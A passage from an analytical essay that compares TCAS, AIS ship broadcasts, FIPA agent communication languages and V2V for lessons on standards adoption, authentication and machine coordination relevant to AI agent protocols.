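TCAS also helps against aircraft that lack it. If the other aircraft has only an altitude-reporting transponder, TCAS chooses a direction by itself. If the transponder doesn't report altitude, the pilots get an alert but no instruction. TCAS can't detect an aircraft without a working transponder. The first buyer's protection therefore depends on how many other aircraft have transponders. If 80% report their altitude, TCAS can give instructions in about 80% of encounters from the first day. Like V2V, some collision-avoidance systems of the late 1960s and early 1970s could protect an aircraft only from others with the same equipment.

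The FAA, the US aviation regulator, describes safety studies in which the collision-avoidance system TCAS cut near-collisions by more than 90%, though it also caused a few new ones. These results depend on pilots responding as the designers expected.

Governments made TCAS compulsory after a series of disasters. A collision over the Grand Canyon killed 128 people in 1956 and started the search for a collision-avoidance system. After another collision over Cerritos, California, in 1986, Congress required TCAS on larger passenger aircraft in US airspace, with a final deadline at the end of 1993. The law applied to foreign airlines too, so their long-range aircraft carried TCAS to Europe and Asia before authorities there required it. Some foreign airlines then added it to their short-haul aircraft voluntarily. Europe's requirement began in 2000 and a worldwide one in 2003. TCAS entered regular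 US service only in 1990, after the law passed, so it is unclear how many American airlines would have bought it otherwise.

### Conflicting instructions over Überlingen

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet approached each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was responsible for both while also guiding a late arrival from a second screen ten feet away. Maintenance had disabled his visual collision alert. It had also disabled the main telephone system, so a German controller who had noticed the danger couldn't reach him. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* describes the sequence of events.

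| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS traffic alert | TCAS traffic alert |
| 43 | Controller orders a descent | |
| 36 | TCAS: climb | TCAS: descend |
| 29 | Controller repeats the order to descend | |
| 22 | | TCAS: descend faster |
| 13 | | Crew reports a TCAS descent, but the controller is at the other screen |
| 8 | TCAS: climb faster | |

The two computers had correctly issued instructions in opposite directions. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb, but the commander replied that the controller was guiding them down. Both aircraft descended until they collided, killing all 71 people on board.

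Each crew followed its training. The Tupolev's manual treated controllers' instructions as most important and TCAS as an additional aid, while the Boeing's operator trained pilots to follow TCAS even against a controller's instructions. The TCAS manufacturer's guide described the system as a backup to air traffic control. Investigators thought pilots could take this to mean that the controller had priority.

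A near miss in January 2001 had already shown the danger of conflicting instructions. A Japan Airlines Boeing 747 obeyed a mistaken order to descend instead of following its TCAS instruction to climb, while the other aircraft descended as its own TCAS instructed. The pilots could see each other's aircraft and avoided a collision, but the sudden maneuver seriously injured nine people. Japan's recommendations to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations aviation agency, came a few weeks after Überlingen.

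ICAO adopted stronger procedures in March 2003, emphasizing that pilots should follow a resolution advisory and never maneuver in the opposite direction. The procedures took effect that November. Under US guidance, a pilot may still disregard an advisory if following it would endanger the aircraft, or if the crew can clearly see the other aircraft and stay clear of it. If a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not contradict it.

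The software needed a correction too. TCAS could already reverse its instructions during an encounter, but this worked poorly when one crew disobeyed and two aircraft at nearly the same altitude both climbed or both descended. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018), engineers proposed a change in 2004. The corrected version came out in 2008, six years after the crash.

Überlingen shows, as V2V's history doesn't, that a correct agreement between two machines can fail if a person with authority over one of them gives a conflicting order. The parties therefore need to know in advance which instruction takes priority. With TCAS, the machine's instruction does, because only seconds remain and the other aircraft's maneuver depends on it. The same rule could be wrong for two AI agents negotiating a purchase, because an owner usually has time to intervene.

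### Ship broadcasts that anyone can fake

Ships use the Automatic Identification System (AIS) to broadcast their identity, position, course and speed by radio every few seconds while under way. Since 2004, international rules have required it on passenger ships and on cargo ships of 300 gross tonnage or more that sail internationally. An AIS message is similar to the Basic Safety Message but has no digital signature. The legal requirement solved the first-adopter problem that V2V still has.

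The lack of signatures makes some kinds of deception easy. SkyTruth's *Analysis Shows Intercepted Oil Tanker Demonstrated Spoofing Activity* (2026) concluded that the operators of the tanker *Skipper* had probably falsified its position in the Persian Gulf for several days in July 2025. A satellite that passed over the reported location detected no ship there. The tanker probably broadcast false positions again off the northern coast of South America for about six weeks that autumn.

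A ship can also broadcast a false position without its crew intending to. During the Iran war in March 2026, interference with satellite navigation gave ships in and around the Strait of Hormuz wrong positions, which AIS then sent to every ship in range. Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can’t trust their navigation screens* describes supertankers that appeared to circle over dry land. The maritime security information center JMIC (2026) reported abnormal positions from several hundred vessels.

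The UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *The Race to Cross the Strait of Hormuz* (2026) links the interference to a near halt in commercial traffic, though the war was also a reason to stay away. Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference Complicates Navigation as Hormuz Shipping Disruption Deepens* reports that some operators switched off AIS. This made their ships harder for others to avoid. Two tankers collided near the strait in June 2025, during an earlier period of interference. Windward's *Track Vessel Activity in the Strait of Hormuz* puts the number of affected vessels at about 1,000, but that doesn't establish that a false position caused the collision.

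Attackers have also sent false AIS signals for ships that don't exist. *Industry Guidance on the Safe Management of Vessel Transit* (2026), from the shipping association BIMCO, warns that they placed these signals near ships' routes to make crews change course or speed. It advises crews to prioritize radar and what they can see.

As with road vehicles, signatures would help against invented ships but not against *Skipper*'s operators, who controlled a genuine AIS unit, or against errors from disrupted satellite receivers. Radar or a satellite image can help in all three cases.

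### Agent languages based on beliefs

The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) came out of a US defense research program that began around 1990. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body founded in 1996, later produced the Agent Communication Language, FIPA ACL. Both languages drew on speech act theory, the philosophical idea that people do things by speaking, such as asking or promising.

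Each message therefore has a type that names the act it performs. The planning agent from earlier sections could send a "request" message with the content "plan a route to the airport". The vendor's agent could answer with "agree" or "refuse" and, if it agrees, later send the route in an "inform" message. Software can recognize a refusal from the message's type without interpreting the rest.

FIPA also defined what each message type meant in terms of the sender's mental state. To "inform" a client that a road is open, an agent has to believe it is open, intend the client to believe it too, and not think the client already does. That last condition rules out ordinary business messages, such as repeating an agreed price to close a deal. The client cannot check the first condition. If the road turns out to be closed, the agent may have lied or made a mistake, and only a lie would break the rule.

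The computer scientist Munindar Singh objected that an agent's beliefs and intentions can't be determined uniformly when different companies build the agents. His paper *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* instead defines messages by their public meaning. An offer, for instance, could commit a seller to deliver once the buyer pays. If the buyer pays and nothing arrives, an outsider can establish the breach without knowing what the seller's agent believed.

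This view gained support among specialists. *Research Directions in Agent Communication* (Chopra, Artikis and colleagues, 2011) records agreement among nine researchers that FIPA's definitions were unsuitable for open systems and that commitments were an important replacement. Andrew Jones and Alexander Artikis, however, thought other concepts were needed too. Amit Chopra favored commitments but warned that when messages cross in transit, a customer may conclude that a merchant is committed while the merchant concludes that it is not.

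### Why few companies adopted them

Companies used agent software in logistics, defense and other fields, but agents built on FIPA standards never became common on the open web. One explanation is FIPA's definitions, which *LAP* (2026) calls impractical to implement and verify in working systems. That can't be the full explanation, because commitment-based languages avoided the problem and Chopra and colleagues still described their field's impact as "somewhat muted".

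Another explanation is that FIPA standardized the form of messages without ensuring that agents understood the content the same way. A FIPA message could name the vocabulary it used, but *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) argues that this identified the problem without solving it. Petrova and colleagues recount that in the Agentcities experiment, agents that complied with the standards still needed separate agreements before they could work together.

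FIPA also faced competition from ordinary web services, a simpler technology that handled short, independent requests instead of the long, structured conversations FIPA agents held. Greenwood, Lyell and colleagues observed that many developers had come to prefer web services, and worked on a specification for connecting FIPA agents to them.

Demand may have been the bigger problem. Petrova and colleagues argue that agents of the time weren't capable enough to justify complex standards. FIPA's *Intelligent agents from theory to practice* acknowledges that the organization began as a plan for future needs rather than a response to existing problems. *Technology Diffusion* (McKean, Shorter and colleagues, 2007) adds that agent technology was worth more when others used it too, that development methods were immature and that several organizations were developing competing standards. Telecommunications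 companies paid for agent research but rarely risked using agents in their main networks.

These explanations are compatible, and no experiment distinguished between them. A lack of immediate benefit has the best evidence, because it can explain why both belief-based and commitment-based languages saw limited use. Some of the ideas survived. *LAP* traces A2A's task states to FIPA's rules for delegating work, though A2A doesn't define messages by an agent's beliefs.

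### Which lessons survive

| System | Stand-alone value | Compulsion | Authentication | Binding coordination | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS | High, because it uses existing transponders | National laws, then a worldwide rule | No digital signatures | Computers choose opposite directions and pilots must normally comply | Standard on large airliners |
| AIS | Low for collision avoidance | Worldwide rule for larger ships | No digital signatures | None | Nearly universal on those ships |
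| KQML and FIPA ACL | Some within one company, little between strangers | None | Not part of a message's meaning | Standard conversations, but no outside enforcement | Limited |
| V2V | Almost none | US proposal withdrawn; drafts in China and India | Signed messages with pseudonym certificates | Separate standard, rarely used | Low |

The adoption condition from the V2V economics holds up best. TCAS benefited its first buyers and also became compulsory, while AIS offered little benefit at first and relied on compulsion. V2V and the agent languages, when used between strangers, had neither early benefits nor compulsion, and both struggled. Checking messages against independent evidence still matters too, since many of the false AIS positions came from genuine ships.

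The example of FIPA makes it look less likely that a single standard would have rescued V2V. FIPA offered agents a common language, and researchers built software for it, but few companies had a pressing reason to use it.

AIS and TCAS also weaken the claim that strong authentication has to come before wide use. V2V has the most elaborate security of the four and very few users, though its security may not have held it back. AIS also shows the risk of leaving authentication out. Adding signatures to AIS now would require a changeover on ships around the world, as slow and awkward as replacing the signatures in V2V.

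The aircraft collision-avoidance system TCAS shows that machines from competing manufacturers can coordinate in an emergency, which makes V2V's slow progress on maneuver agreements look less inevitable. But it is weak evidence that AI agents can bargain with each other, because their owners may want opposite outcomes and the agents have many more options than climbing or descending.

### How the choice of cases could mislead

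With only four systems and so many differences between them, several explanations fit equally well. Governments required the two widely adopted systems and not the other two, but the adopted systems also had professional operators. Trained crews run airliners and large ships, while ordinary drivers would have used V2V. Governments may also have chosen to require systems that already looked likely to work, in which case some of the systems' success came from their own strengths rather than the requirement.

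Choosing other cases would change the pattern. McKean and colleagues point out that the internet's basic protocols were voluntary standards. These protocols spread widely without a general legal requirement and originally had little built-in authentication. If they replaced AIS in the table, compulsion would look much less important.

The available evidence is also uneven. Plane crashes are investigated in detail and false ship positions make the news, but uneventful flights and accurate positions get little attention. Much of the history of agent languages comes from researchers who helped create them or were promoting a replacement.

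The results of these comparisons also depend on when they are made. In 1985, almost 30 years after the Grand Canyon collision, engineers had abandoned several designs and no airline used TCAS in regular service. A comparison written that year could reasonably have listed aircraft collision avoidance as a failure. V2V is now about as old as that effort was in 1985, and agent protocols are only about two years old.
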